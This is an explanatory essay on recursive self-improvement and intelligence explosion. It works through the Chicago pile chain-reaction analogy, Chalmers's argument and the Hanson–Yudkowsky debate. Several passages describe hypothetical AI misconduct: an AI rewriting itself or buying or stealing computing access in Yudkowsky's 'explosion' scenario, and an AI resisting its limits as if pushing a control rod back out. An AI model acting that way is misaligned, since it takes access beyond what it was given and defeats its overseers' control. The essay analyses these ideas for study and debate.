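# Whether AI progress could become a self-reinforcing loop without human intervention

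## How AI systems are built and what it would mean for AI to build them

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which are then better at building the next ones. People may still do much of the work, a little of it or none. If the process compressed years of AI progress into months or less, the result would be an intelligence explosion, an idea that the British mathematician I. J. Good set out in 1965. Some researchers liken it to a nuclear chain reaction, which grows by itself once it passes a threshold. Others reply that the comparison is misleading because AI research also depends on people, computing power and data, and its problems get harder as the easy ones are solved. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems already write most of the code inside the companies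 that build them.

### How developers make a new model

The AI systems discussed here are large neural networks, which are programs that use billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Developers show the network examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors, so nobody writes its rules by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the development process into stages, from collecting data to monitoring the finished product, and notes that they overlap in practice.

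Commercial developers keep most details of how they build AI systems secret, but the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle, publishes its own. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the data, code and running times behind a language model with 32 billion weights, which makes it a convenient example.

The work starts with ideas, such as a new mixture of training text or a more efficient way to do the arithmetic. Researchers turn an idea into code and try it on a small model, because a full-sized trial would cost too much. The Olmo team developed its training recipe on models of 7 billion weights or fewer, then applied it to the large one. But small models may score no better than chance on hard mathematics or programming questions, so researchers can't tell a good idea from a bad one by the scores. The team therefore measured how much probability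 a small model gave to the correct answer, which starts to change before the test score does.

The long training run, called pre-training, comes next. The network works through an enormous body of text and learns to predict how it continues. Olmo's text contained 5.5 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Training on it took about 45 days, first on 512 and then on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. Two shorter phases of training on selected material brought the stage to about 47 days. Leading developers use tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months, according to Bengio and colleagues.

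A pre-trained model can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, the model imitates worked examples, learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and practises on problems while a program or a person scores its attempts. Post-training took about nine days for Olmo 3. Researchers have little theory to guide them in post-training, so the team ran each step several times with different settings, tested the results and chose among them. In one trial, the team ran four settings side by side for 36 hours, on 256 chips each, then spent about 12 more hours testing and choosing.

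Developers alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specification, and then someone decides whether to deploy it. Deployment can mean releasing the model to customers or using it only inside the company. Internal use matters most for recursive self-improvement, because even before its public release, a model can help the company's researchers develop its successor.

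The whole Olmo sequence ran for about 56 days and would cost $2.75 million at a rental price of $2 per chip per hour. That figure leaves out the research that produced the recipe. The research group Epoch AI found in 2026 that final training runs make up a small share of what OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, spend on computing power for research and development. Extra researchers, human or artificial, would therefore need more chips well before a final run.

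Compute is the computing power that developers use to train AI systems, run them and test research ideas. Developers use data mainly in training. Pre-training uses text from across the internet, and post-training uses examples, ratings and problems, a growing share of which other models generate. People clean and label data, think of experiments, write code, restart crashed runs and choose between versions. Research labour is the thinking and coding in this work, whether people or AI systems do it. Software progress is the gain in capability from the same chips when research labour produces better algorithms, data, code or methods.

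AI building AI would mean AI systems doing the research work. Each generation of systems would add to the effective workforce, which would then produce a better generation. That workforce could be very large, since a developer can run as many copies of a model as its chips allow. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers, and if they cost about as much to run as today's systems, a single leading developer's chips could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

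### The argument of Good and Chalmers

Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the idea that machines could design better machines to a 1959 paper by Good and finds a related warning from Alan Turing in 1951. Good (1962) imagined educating a machine, teaching it how it was built and asking it to design a larger and more economical one. Later writers quote the version in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine by 2000.

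The philosopher David Chalmers gave the argument a stricter form. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, defines three levels: AI at least as intelligent as an average person, AI beyond the most intelligent person, and AI as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument climbs from one level to the next. Put in terms of AI research, its premises are:

1. AI systems come to match people at designing AI systems.
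2. Each gain in ability brings a comparable gain in the ability to design the next system.
3. Nothing halts the series.

If all of Chalmers's premises hold, AI systems will keep improving until they far exceed human ability. Chalmers allowed centuries for human-level AI and decades for each later step, so his conclusion also covers progress much slower than what is now called an intelligence explosion.

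Researchers dispute every premise, but some more than others. They now mostly debate when, rather than whether, AI will match people at designing AI, and which tasks will take it longest. In 2010, Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI before 2040. Chan and colleagues think AI systems are on track to automate most, and possibly all, AI research within a few years.

The argument depends most on the claim that gains in design ability keep pace with gains in ability. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis and says it is perhaps the most promising target for an opponent. If each generation is 10% better than the one before, ability rises a hundredfold in 49 generations. Chalmers's example of how the thesis might fail is that the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on. Every system would still be better than its maker, but ability would never rise more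 than about 21% above its starting point.

Thorstad (2022) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the growth assumptions behind the hypothesis are scientifically implausible. Part of the evidence, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, is that transistor counts in the best circuits rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but exponential improvements in hardware have brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction.

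This evidence is weaker than it looks, because it concerns how performance responds to hardware, whereas the proportionality thesis concerns how the ability to design AI responds to gains in AI. It also depends on the scale used to measure performance. Equal steps in chess rating multiply the odds of winning by equal factors, so a straight line in ratings is exponential growth in the odds. Chalmers concedes that the choice of scale is a problem for the argument's defenders too, since for almost any measure of intelligence on which the argument succeeds, there is a rescaled one on which it fails. He responds by admitting only measures that agree well enough with intuitive ones. For readers who doubt that intelligence is a single thing, Chalmers also restates the argument in terms of a specific capacity, such as programming, that helps to produce more of itself. In much recent work, researchers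 take a similar approach and study how much software progress a given amount of research labour yields.

Disasters, resource shortages, unwillingness to continue or active prevention could halt the series, according to Chalmers. He thinks the most likely reason is that people, or the AI systems themselves, would choose to stop. Chan and colleagues focus more on practical limits: compute for experiments, training data, tasks that are hard to automate, and training runs that take months.

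### Four properties of a loop

A loop can be self-reinforcing, self-sustaining, accelerating or unattended, and writers on the subject often confuse these four properties. A self-sustaining loop is always self-reinforcing, but otherwise each property can occur without the others.

A process is self-reinforcing if its results raise the rate at which it produces further results. For example, a new café's customers tell their friends, some of whom come and then tell theirs. Word of mouth may still fade after a few rounds, and then the owner has to keep advertising. Similarly, automation might speed up AI research at first, but progress could then slow because each round of improvement adds too little to the next.

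A self-sustaining loop keeps up its pace even if inputs from outside don't grow. For example, a savings account with a fixed 3% interest rate keeps growing by 3% a year even if the saver never makes another deposit, because the interest is added to the balance and earns interest too. The account does not accelerate in the sense that matters for AI progress, since its percentage growth rate stays the same.

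If a savings account paid a higher rate on a larger balance, the balance would grow faster and faster. AI progress could accelerate in the same way if each round of improvement brought a bigger gain, or if each round took less time. Chalmers discusses a thought experiment in which computers double in speed for every two years of their designers' work, and the designers are programs running on those computers. Each doubling makes the designers work twice as fast, so the doublings take two years, then one, then six months. Infinitely many would fit into four years, though physical limits would prevent this in practice.

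AI progress can also accelerate because of outside inputs, such as investors paying for more chips. Acceleration alone is therefore not enough to establish that AI is causing it.

An unattended loop runs from one turn to the next with no human work or decision in between. A loop can be unattended without being self-reinforcing, or self-reinforcing without being unattended. A thermostat and boiler can run unattended all winter, but their loop is the opposite of self-reinforcing, since warmth switches the heating off. Savings still compound if the saver receives interest by cheque and promptly deposits each one, but every turn then depends on a person. Similarly, AI research could accelerate sharply while people still approved each training run, or a laboratory could let AI systems work around the clock without supervision and get less from every round.

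### Loops through software, chips and factories

Computer engineering already has a feedback loop in which better chips power better design tools, which help engineers design better chips. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI research may differ because AI systems would do more of the work on the next generation. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, distinguishes three cases according to which part of the work AI systems take over.

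In the software loop, AI systems improve algorithms, data and training methods, and the next model runs on existing chips. In the chip-technology loop, AI systems do the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia (which designs AI chips), TSMC (which manufactures them) and ASML (which makes the machines that print them), so the same number of factories produces better chips. In the chip-production loop, AI systems and robots also do the physical work, from mining raw materials to building and running the factories, and the number of chips grows. Forethought expects the loops to start in that order and add to one another until they include the whole industrial base behind AI.

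Most recent work looks at software first, and Chan and colleagues give two reasons for this. AI systems are improving quickly at the research that produces software advances, and a better system can be used for AI research almost immediately, while new hardware typically requires years of manufacturing and construction. Forethought adds that AI companies have direct access to their own workflows and can generate the data they need to automate them. In chipmaking, by contrast, much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice at other firms, and hardware experiments have to take place in the physical world. Automating chip production would also require advanced robotics, where AI has progressed relatively slowly.

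Software is also the loop that Forethought considers least likely to accelerate. Setting aside regulation and conflict, it puts the odds of acceleration at roughly 50% for software alone, 75% for software and chip technology together, and 90% when factories are included. The odds rise because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, at least while raw materials last, and better designs increase output further. These odds are judgements more than measurements, but they imply that progress could still accelerate through the other loops if the software loop faded. In one scenario that Forethought finds fairly plausible, software and chip technology together fail to accelerate progress, but a loop through the whole industrial base then begins at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and eventually becomes extremely fast.

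## The nuclear chain reaction and what it was used to argue

A nuclear chain reaction is a self-reinforcing loop with an exact threshold. The reaction grows by itself above the threshold and fades below it unless something keeps feeding it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has used this behaviour to argue that AI could improve slowly for a long time and then very quickly. The strength of the argument depends on details of the physics, such as how soon each fission leads to the next.

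### Fission and the multiplication factor

The nucleus of a uranium atom can split in two when a neutron, one of the particles that make up nuclei, strikes it. This process, called fission, releases energy and usually two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982), the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the first evidence of fission in 1938, when they bombarded uranium with neutrons and discovered barium, a much lighter element, in the residue. In April 1939, two teams at Columbia University published experiments showing that fission emits extra neutrons, which meant that a chain reaction might be possible.

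Many of those neutrons never cause another fission. Some escape from the uranium. Impurities absorb others, and so does uranium-238, the common form of uranium, which rarely splits. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes after these losses. At k = 1, each fission causes one more on average, and physicists call the reaction critical.

Neutrons escape through the surface, so a larger lump of uranium loses a smaller share of them and has a higher k. The critical mass is the amount at which k reaches 1. It varies with the material's purity, its shape and what surrounds it.

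Graphite raised k in the first reactors. Neutrons leave a splitting nucleus at high speed, but slow ones are much more likely to split uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that does most of the fissioning. Graphite slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Engineers call such a material a moderator, a confusing name because it suggests something that calms the reaction. The U.S. Department of Energy's *CP-1 Goes Critical* points out that an outsider might have found so much moderating material comforting until they learned that it was there to increase fission. Control rods contain a substance such as cadmium that absorbs neutrons. Operators push the rods in to lower k and pull them out to raise it.

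### Either side of the threshold

Suppose k is 0.5 and a physicist puts one neutron into the uranium. On average, it leads to half a neutron in the next generation, a quarter in the one after that, and so on. The reaction still dies out, but the average total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 neutrons, including the first.

For any k below 1, the total is 1/(1 − k), which is 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. A loop below the threshold can amplify its input a great deal, but it stops when the input stops. If AI research worked the same way, AI systems could multiply the output of human researchers tenfold and still depend on them completely.

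When k is above 1, the reaction grows without an outside source of neutrons. If k is 1.0006, each generation is only 0.06% larger than the one before, but the reaction grows about 1.8 times over a thousand generations and doubles about every 1,155. The table shows how many neutrons would be present if a source supplied one neutron per generation, for values of k slightly below and slightly above 1.

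| Generations | k = 0.9994 | k = 1.0006 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 97 | 103 |
| 1,000 | 752 | 1,370 |
| 10,000 | 1,662 | about 670,000 |

After a hundred generations, the two reactions are hard to tell apart. After ten thousand, the weaker one has almost levelled off at its limit of 1,667, while the stronger one is 400 times larger and still growing. A tiny change in k across the threshold completely alters the long-run outcome, but the difference takes many generations to appear.

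### The Chicago pile

The first reactor was a stack of graphite and uranium bricks, hence the old name "pile". The Italian physicist Enrico Fermi led its construction in a squash court under the stands of the University of Chicago's stadium. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, the researchers first built thirty smaller piles, all too small to sustain a chain reaction, to measure how the materials behaved. The full pile, CP-1, contained more than six tons of uranium metal, 34 tons of uranium oxide and almost 400 tons of graphite. Days before the workers finished it, Fermi predicted almost to the exact brick when its chain reaction would become self-sustaining.

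On 2 December 1942, the physicist George Weil pulled the last control rod out in stages while Fermi watched the neutron counters. After each pull, the count rose and then levelled off where Fermi had predicted. Uranium emits a few neutrons on its own, so the pile always had a small feed. While k was below 1, the neutron level settled at 1/(1 − k) times that feed, as in the formula above. Each pull raised k, so the level settled higher.

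At 3:20 p.m., Weil pulled the rod out another six inches, and the count levelled off again. Five minutes later he pulled it out another foot. Fermi told a colleague that this time the line on the chart would keep climbing. It climbed for 28 minutes, until Fermi ordered the emergency rod back in. The U.S. Department of Energy gives k as 1.0006 and the power as about half a watt.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) gives the chain reaction's doubling time as two minutes, in a passage that draws on Richard Rhodes's 1986 history of the atomic bomb. Over 28 minutes, that is fourteen doublings, or a rise of about 16,000-fold.

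### Why the operators had time to act

A doubling time of two minutes is surprisingly slow for a reaction between particles that move at kilometres per second. It is this slow because a few of the neutrons come out late. Fission emits most of its neutrons, called prompt neutrons, at once. About 0.6% are delayed neutrons, which appear only when the fragments of the split nucleus decay.

*Nuclear Reactions* (Denker, 2021), a set of notes whose author disclaims any expertise, says that in a graphite reactor a prompt neutron takes about 100 microseconds to cause the next fission and a delayed one about 13 seconds. These figures agree well with Yudkowsky's. The average generation lasts about 0.08 seconds, almost entirely because of the 0.6% of neutrons that are delayed. A doubling takes 1,155 generations, or about a minute and a half, which is close to the recorded two minutes. With prompt neutrons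 alone, the same k would double the reaction in about a tenth of a second, as Yudkowsky also calculates.

The pile ran at the slower pace because its prompt neutrons could not sustain the reaction by themselves. Without the 0.6% of neutrons that were delayed, k was only 0.9946, so the reaction would have died out. It could therefore grow only as fast as the delayed neutrons arrived. If the operators had raised k above about 1.0065, a threshold called prompt criticality, the prompt neutrons alone would have been enough, and the reaction would have grown much too fast for the control rods to stop it.

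In a bomb, conventional explosives compress the nuclear material far beyond prompt criticality, to a k of perhaps 2.3. At that value, a single fission can grow to a trillion trillion in about 66 generations, each a few nanoseconds long. At the Chicago pile's k, the same growth would take about 92,000 generations. The speed of a chain reaction therefore depends on both the multiplication factor and the generation time, and either one alone is a poor guide to it. The AI counterpart of generation time is how long one generation of AI systems takes to produce the next.

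### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky's chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) begins the nuclear story in 1933, when Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said that anyone who hoped to get power from splitting atoms was "talking moonshine". Physicists then needed hours or weeks of work to split a handful of nuclei. Nine years later, Fermi's reactor was splitting billions every second. Yudkowsky concluded that AI might also make a huge jump in intelligence once it passed some threshold.

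The argument has two parts. The first is that progress before a threshold is a poor guide to progress after it. An observer in Chicago who knew nothing about neutrons would have seen the count rise and level off all day, and would have expected the same after the last pull of the rod. The second is that progress can be much faster after the threshold. People took weeks to stack the bricks, but once the pile was critical, the pace depended on the neutrons. By analogy, human researchers might take decades to build an AI system that can improve itself, and the system might then improve much faster.

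In the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky is more cautious. A footnote observes that uranium atoms are not intelligent and says that the author intends no argument by analogy, only a simple process on the way to a more complicated one. The paper's real subject is what Yudkowsky calls returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much extra thinking ability an AI system gains by spending its present ability on improving itself. It uses k as a metaphor for those returns and describes three scenarios:

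- **Fizzle (k below 1).** Each improvement requires exponentially more work. In Yudkowsky's example, an amount of work w yields a gain of only log(w), and reinvesting the gain yields log(w + log(w)). If w is 1,000, the first round gives 6.908 and the second 6.915, after which the figure hardly moves.
- **Combustion (k slightly above 1).** AI systems join an economy that already reinvests its gains, and growth speeds up gradually. Yudkowsky associates this view with the economist Robin Hanson, who has predicted that the world economy could come to double in between a month and a year.
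- **Explosion (prompt k far above 1).** An AI system rewrites its own software, or buys or steals access to many more computers, and becomes much more capable before anyone has had time to build a new chip factory.

Rewriting software corresponds to a prompt neutron and building a chip factory to a delayed one. Yudkowsky's fast scenario is a prompt one, so it requires the quick improvements to sustain the loop without the slow ones, which is a stronger condition than a k above 1.

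Yudkowsky discussed the Chicago pile again in 2025, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written with Nate Soares. The book's online supplement, *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, stresses understanding more than speed. The pile had no reactor vessel or containment building, and it stood in the middle of a large city. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it was safe anyway because Fermi knew the rules that governed it. He knew about delayed neutrons and could calculate how close he was to prompt criticality, so he stopped at a k of 1.0006. A team that kept adding bricks to see what happened might have turned a useless pile into a lethal one by raising k a little more than half a percent. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI developers are much more like that team than like Fermi.

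### Two nuclear jumps that people confuse

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, distinguishes two sudden jumps in nuclear history in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (2015). The one most people remember is the jump in the power of weapons. In 1940, nobody had made an explosive even twice as effective as TNT. By 1945 the best was 4,500 times as effective, and by 1960 about 5 million times. Yudkowsky's comparison with AI is about the other jump, which takes place inside a single pile when it becomes critical.

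Criticality explains very little of the jump in explosive power from chemical to nuclear weapons. Chemical explosives also work by chain reactions, as Grace points out, so the difference was the source of energy. Nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, and there is no natural source in between. Physicists discovered fission less than seven years before the first nuclear explosion. Even if nuclear weapons had not needed a critical mass and had improved smoothly over those years, they would still have made about a thousand years of progress at the earlier rate.

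Grace advises against inferring from the atomic bomb that AI is especially likely to arrive abruptly. The same caution applies to Rutherford's remark. He made it five years before fission was discovered, and the reactions he knew about could not sustain a chain. His forecast failed because of that discovery, and further study of the older reactions would not have revealed a threshold in them. The story is good evidence that eminent experts can be wrong about what is possible, but it gives little reason to think that AI research has a threshold of its own.

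### How much warning the pile gave

Someone counting neutrons could tell how far the pile was from its threshold from measurements made safely below it. Below the threshold, the neutron count levels off at a value proportional to 1/(1 − k), so one divided by that value shrinks steadily to zero as k approaches 1. Someone watching only the pile's power would have had little warning, because it was still only half a watt when Fermi shut the pile down.

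A similar warning might exist for AI. If AI research approached its threshold gradually, AI systems would first multiply the work of human researchers by two, then by ten, then by a hundred, and their developers could notice. But the pile gave such good warning partly because its builders raised k in very small steps, a layer of bricks or a few inches of rod at a time. If a single new model instead raised the AI counterpart of k from 0.5 to 1.5, AI systems would have no more than doubled the work of human researchers before that model arrived.

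Even small steps eventually reach the threshold, and the last one can look like all the others. In the Chicago experiment, the reaction in the world's most advanced pile was still levelling off at 3:20 p.m. but no longer did so five minutes later. Slightly weaker AI systems would come before any explosive one, as critics of the idea of a sudden intelligence explosion sometimes point out, but in Chicago the slightly weaker version came only minutes earlier.

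The crossing may also be hard to see when it happens, as the table above suggests. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) finds the same in a mathematical model of AI research. Just above the threshold, progress in the model looks almost like ordinary acceleration. Below it, progress can still be fast if people put in enough money and computing power. Neither the speed of progress nor the level of AI ability shows which side of the threshold AI research is on. In the model, that depends on whether better AI speeds up progress faster than problems get harder.

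Yudkowsky's combustion scenario raises a different difficulty. If science and industry already reinvest their gains and have grown roughly exponentially for decades, then k for the whole world economy is already slightly above 1, so AI would not push it past that threshold. AI would instead speed up growth by raising k or shortening each generation. Both could happen gradually, and the acceleration would then show up in ordinary statistics for years before it became extreme.

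### Fermi's theory and its missing counterpart in AI

Fermi could calculate k in advance because fission is a simple process. The average number of neutrons per fission is fixed, and physicists could measure how strongly each material absorbs them. Researchers have no comparable theory of AI. Yudkowsky conceded this in 2013, writing that nobody should expect to predict when AI progress would take off the way Fermi predicted which pull of a control rod would start a self-sustaining reaction. He hoped it might be possible to answer the cruder question of whether self-improving AI could pass the threshold at all.

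More recent work has supplied formulas but not yet the numbers to put into them. Burtsev's model yields an exact threshold, but the paper notes that existing tests of AI systems do not measure how an improvement in the systems' research ability affects the productivity of later AI development. Fermi would have been in roughly the same position if he had known the definition of k but had been unable to measure how many neutrons each fission released.

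People draw opposite conclusions from this ignorance. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* presents both in a dialogue about bricks that warm up when stacked together, in a world where nobody understands why. Simplicio argues that there is no reason to stop stacking if scientists can't agree where the threshold is. Salviati replies that when many leading scientists expect a lethal explosion and can't calculate where it starts, that is a reason to worry more. Salviati has the better argument if both accept that a threshold exists. With AI, however, people also disagree about whether a threshold is within reach, and ignorance alone can't establish that one is.

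Good theory can also fail. In the Castle Bravo test of 1954, an American hydrogen bomb exploded with three times the expected energy because its designers had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would not react. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that Fermi might have met a similar surprise. If some unknown effect had raised k to 1.02 as the neutron level climbed, the pile's power would have grown too fast for anyone to respond.

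The supplement is less convincing when it attributes the safe outcome to understanding alone. Fermi's group also had several ways to stop the reaction. The U.S. Department of Energy describes an automatic control rod, an emergency rod held by a rope that a man stood ready to cut with an axe, and a squad on a platform ready to flood the pile with a cadmium solution. Each group rehearsed its part. The automatic rod dropped into the pile during the experiment because someone had set its trigger too low. The physicists knew from theory that cadmium would work and that they would have time to use it, but they still prepared these safeguards. Even if people could predict the course of AI research, they might not have equally reliable ways to stop it.

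### A reaction that repeats and a problem that changes

The Chicago pile's run used up fewer than one in ten trillion of its uranium-235 atoms, so the last generation of neutrons passed through practically the same uranium as the first. As a result, k stayed at 1.0006 and the curve was a clean exponential.

AI research does not repeat itself in this way, because once researchers have found a better algorithm, the next generation of AI systems has to look for a different improvement, which is often harder to find. In nuclear terms, k is each round's gain divided by the previous round's gain. If k starts at 1.5 and falls by 5% every round, the gains grow for eight rounds, reaching about six times the original gain, and then shrink. During those eight rounds, the process would look like a chain reaction well above its threshold.

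Similarly, in Burtsev's model, AI research that has passed the threshold can drop back below it as problems get harder. Only a major new idea that opens up easier problems can then lift it back above the threshold. The paper does not treat this as proof that the acceleration would be small, since a lot can happen before it ends.

In the supplement's dialogue, Simplicio says that every self-reinforcing process eventually reaches a limit. Salviati replies that nuclear explosions do too. A bomb's core blows itself apart within about a microsecond, which brings k below 1, but by then it has released enough energy to destroy a city. A bullet's speed is also limited, but the limit is too high to protect anyone. The reply shows that having a limit does not make a process harmless. It leaves open how far AI could improve before reaching its own limits, which is what people who stress the growing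 difficulty of research dispute.

The comparison also fails in the other direction because, as Yudkowsky remarks, bricks do not try to push a control rod back out or rearrange themselves so that it absorbs fewer neutrons. An AI system pursuing a goal might resist limits in a similar way, and the companies that build AI certainly look for ways around theirs. If computing power runs short, they can buy more or look for methods that need less. Yudkowsky therefore considered economics, which studies how people invest where returns are highest, a better guide to AI than nuclear physics.

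### What the comparison can establish

The LessWrong post *Why AI may not foom* attacks the comparison more directly. ("Foom" is slang for an AI system improving itself explosively, and LessWrong is an online forum that Yudkowsky founded.) One of the post's objections is that we can't infer anything from a chain reaction about how fast AI would improve. Neutron generations are short, but there is no reason to expect AI generations to be short too.

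The post gives the example of an AI system that matches all the world's AI researchers combined. Suppose its software embodies eighty years of their work and the system adds another year's worth every year. The software then improves by little more than 1% a year and takes over half a century to double in quality, even though the loop sustains itself. The example assumes that the system works no faster than those researchers. As the post says, a system with more or faster computers would do better. But the objection still applies to any attempt to use the Chicago pile to predict how fast AI would improve, because the same k in the pile could have meant a doubling time of two minutes or a tenth of a second.

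The other objection is that thinking does not resemble a reaction that must either die out or explode. A person who runs out of quick insights can still search slowly and methodically, and so could an AI system. This persuasively describes how a mind solves a problem, but it is a weaker objection to the claim about AI research as a whole. There, k measures whether each gain leads to a larger or a smaller one, however the AI system arrives at it, and slow progress can continue whether k is above or below 1.

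Defenders can give up much of the comparison and keep its main point. One example is enough to refute the claim that small, gradual changes always have small, gradual effects, or that a process which has always levelled off will do so again. The Chicago pile is a very well documented example. It shows that self-reinforcing processes can have thresholds, and that change beyond a threshold can be faster than the human work that led up to it.

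The example of the chain reaction can't show that AI research is a runaway process, or make this more likely than not. Many self-reinforcing loops never run away, and a critic could argue just as well for steady growth by citing one of them, such as a savings account with a fixed interest rate. Choosing between these examples requires knowing how AI research responds to better AI. Yudkowsky accepted this in 2013 and looked for evidence in the evolution of the human brain, the history of computer chips and the growth of the economy.

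## Comparisons with evolution, science and the economy

Evolution, science, the economy and the chip industry all contain self-reinforcing loops. They resemble AI research more closely than a chain reaction in uranium does, because they depend on finding improvements, and the easy ones can run out. But these loops have behaved very differently. For example, the human population grew faster and faster for most of its history, while chips improved at a fairly steady rate for decades, even though engineers used each generation to design the next.

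### Human evolution

Humans and chimpanzees separated only a few million years ago and share about 95% of their genes, but only humans have built rockets. Yudkowsky used this gap as a warning in the parable *Surprised by Brains* (2008). In it, two observers who have watched life evolve discuss the first apes to use language. The Skeptic says that brains have existed for hundreds of millions of years without designing a single complex machine, and that chimpanzees should be 95% as good as humans at trading ideas. The Believer can't explain why a small change in brains would matter so much, but turns out to be right.

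Humans became so capable without recursive self-improvement, since nobody has ever redesigned the human brain. Yudkowsky made this central to his 2008 debate with Hanson, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He argued that the processes producing improvements have barely changed for most of history. Natural selection produced cats without itself becoming much more sophisticated, and scientists think with the same kind of brain as the first farmers. Progress still sped up, because each discovery made others possible. Yudkowsky argued that an AI system that could rewrite its own design would also improve its ability to make discoveries, so its progress should accelerate far more. He admitted that this was "still mere analogic reasoning".

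Hanson thinks culture explains more of the human advantage than brains do. In *Debating Yudkowsky* (Hanson, 2011), he argues that language, free hands and wide travel let people accumulate one another's discoveries. Culture brings little benefit until a species has enough of it, so humans could pass a threshold in their shared culture and pull far ahead of chimpanzees without any major new feature in the brain. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he attributes language and culture to several modest improvements in the brain.

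Hanson also tested Yudkowsky's account against history. If changes to the thinking process matter most, the arrival of humans should have raised the growth rate far more than farming or industry did, since neither needed a new brain. Hanson found that all three raised it by similar amounts. Yudkowsky replied that he had never meant to predict growth rates, and that population is a poor measure of how well evolution or people solve problems. If a new kind of wolf hunts 20% better, for instance, it may simply replace the old kind, and if it also needs more food, there will be fewer wolves. The reply is reasonable, but it leaves his account with little historical evidence.

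Much of the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky was about whether one AI project could outpace all the others. Hanson expected AI developers to share in each other's advances, as people did when they copied farming and industry from each other. Chimpanzees, in contrast, could not copy human brains. Yudkowsky answered that people can't install an improved brain algorithm even if they know that one exists.

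That dispute over who would gain from faster progress leaves open whether progress would speed up at all. Hanson's forecast of very fast economic growth implies that it could. On the podcast The Jim Rutt Show, he said that an economy run by software copies of human minds could grow much faster than today's, because factories could make new workers as fast as anyone wanted them.

Unlike early humans, language models start with much of the culture that people took millennia to build, because they learn from human writing. They have already passed the threshold that Hanson describes and can't gain from passing it again. But Hanson's view that progress comes from many small innovations does not rule out a loop. If AI research mostly needs many modest contributions, millions of AI workers could supply them without any single brilliant system. Hanson adds that innovations come from diverse users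 and builders, which is a problem if all the workers are copies of the same model.

### Science and civilisation

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, argued in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, that the self-reinforcing loop has been running for centuries. Chollet thought that designing an advanced AI system takes a whole civilisation, with its books, computers and institutions, because no single brain could do it. Civilisation has long used its discoveries to get better at making discoveries, and the result has been roughly steady progress. Chollet judged that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, although far more people were working on it in the later period. Chollet expected better artificial brains to join this process without changing its character.

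In an earlier essay, *The Singularity is not coming*, Chollet (2012) simulated a field with 100 possible discoveries, each with a random value and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers work one after another, and each makes the most valuable set of remaining discoveries that a fixed amount of effort allows. On average, the first researcher's discoveries are worth 801 points, the second's 310 and the third's 246. Chollet concluded that discovery gets exponentially harder, so exponential growth in the number of scientists yields only linear progress. By the same reasoning, a self-improving AI system would face diminishing returns and soon stagnate unless people gave it exponentially growing computing power.

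The simulation does not support such a strong conclusion. In an exponential decline, each score would be the same fraction of the one before, but here the second score is 39% of the first and the third is 79% of the second. The running totals (801, 1,111 and 1,357) rise roughly with the square root of the effort spent. If an AI system's working speed is proportional to its accumulated knowledge, as Chollet assumes, then with square-root returns its growing speed would exactly offset the growing difficulty. Progress would be steady rather than explosive until the pool of discoveries ran low. Chollet also notes that progress could be exponential at first if there were enough big discoveries to find.

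Yudkowsky answered Chollet's 2017 essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017). He broadly agreed that science has recently advanced at a steady pace, but blamed human bureaucracies for this. He also pointed out that world economic output has grown exponentially, which contradicts Chollet's claim that self-improving systems can't achieve exponential growth in practice. This answers the claim well, though exponential growth is still far short of an explosion.

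A more important difference is that better science has never produced scientists quickly. A new microscope helps existing biologists, but training another biologist still takes more than twenty years. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI did all the research, even the present pace of efficiency gains would expand the automated workforce 100-fold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much, at a rate of less than 7% a year. In Chollet's terms, AI progress would itself supply the growing resources that science has always had to get from outside.

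However, more researchers would not speed up progress proportionally. Yudkowsky guessed that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster but had to run their experiments on ordinary computers, progress might be 50 times faster.

### The world economy

For most of history, a larger population did lead to faster growth. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explains this with two assumptions. Everyone has the same chance of inventing something, and everyone can use an invention once it exists, so technology improves at a percentage rate proportional to the population. Better technology then lets the same land feed more people, and the population grows until incomes fall back to subsistence. Together, these assumptions imply that

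population growth rate = constant × population.

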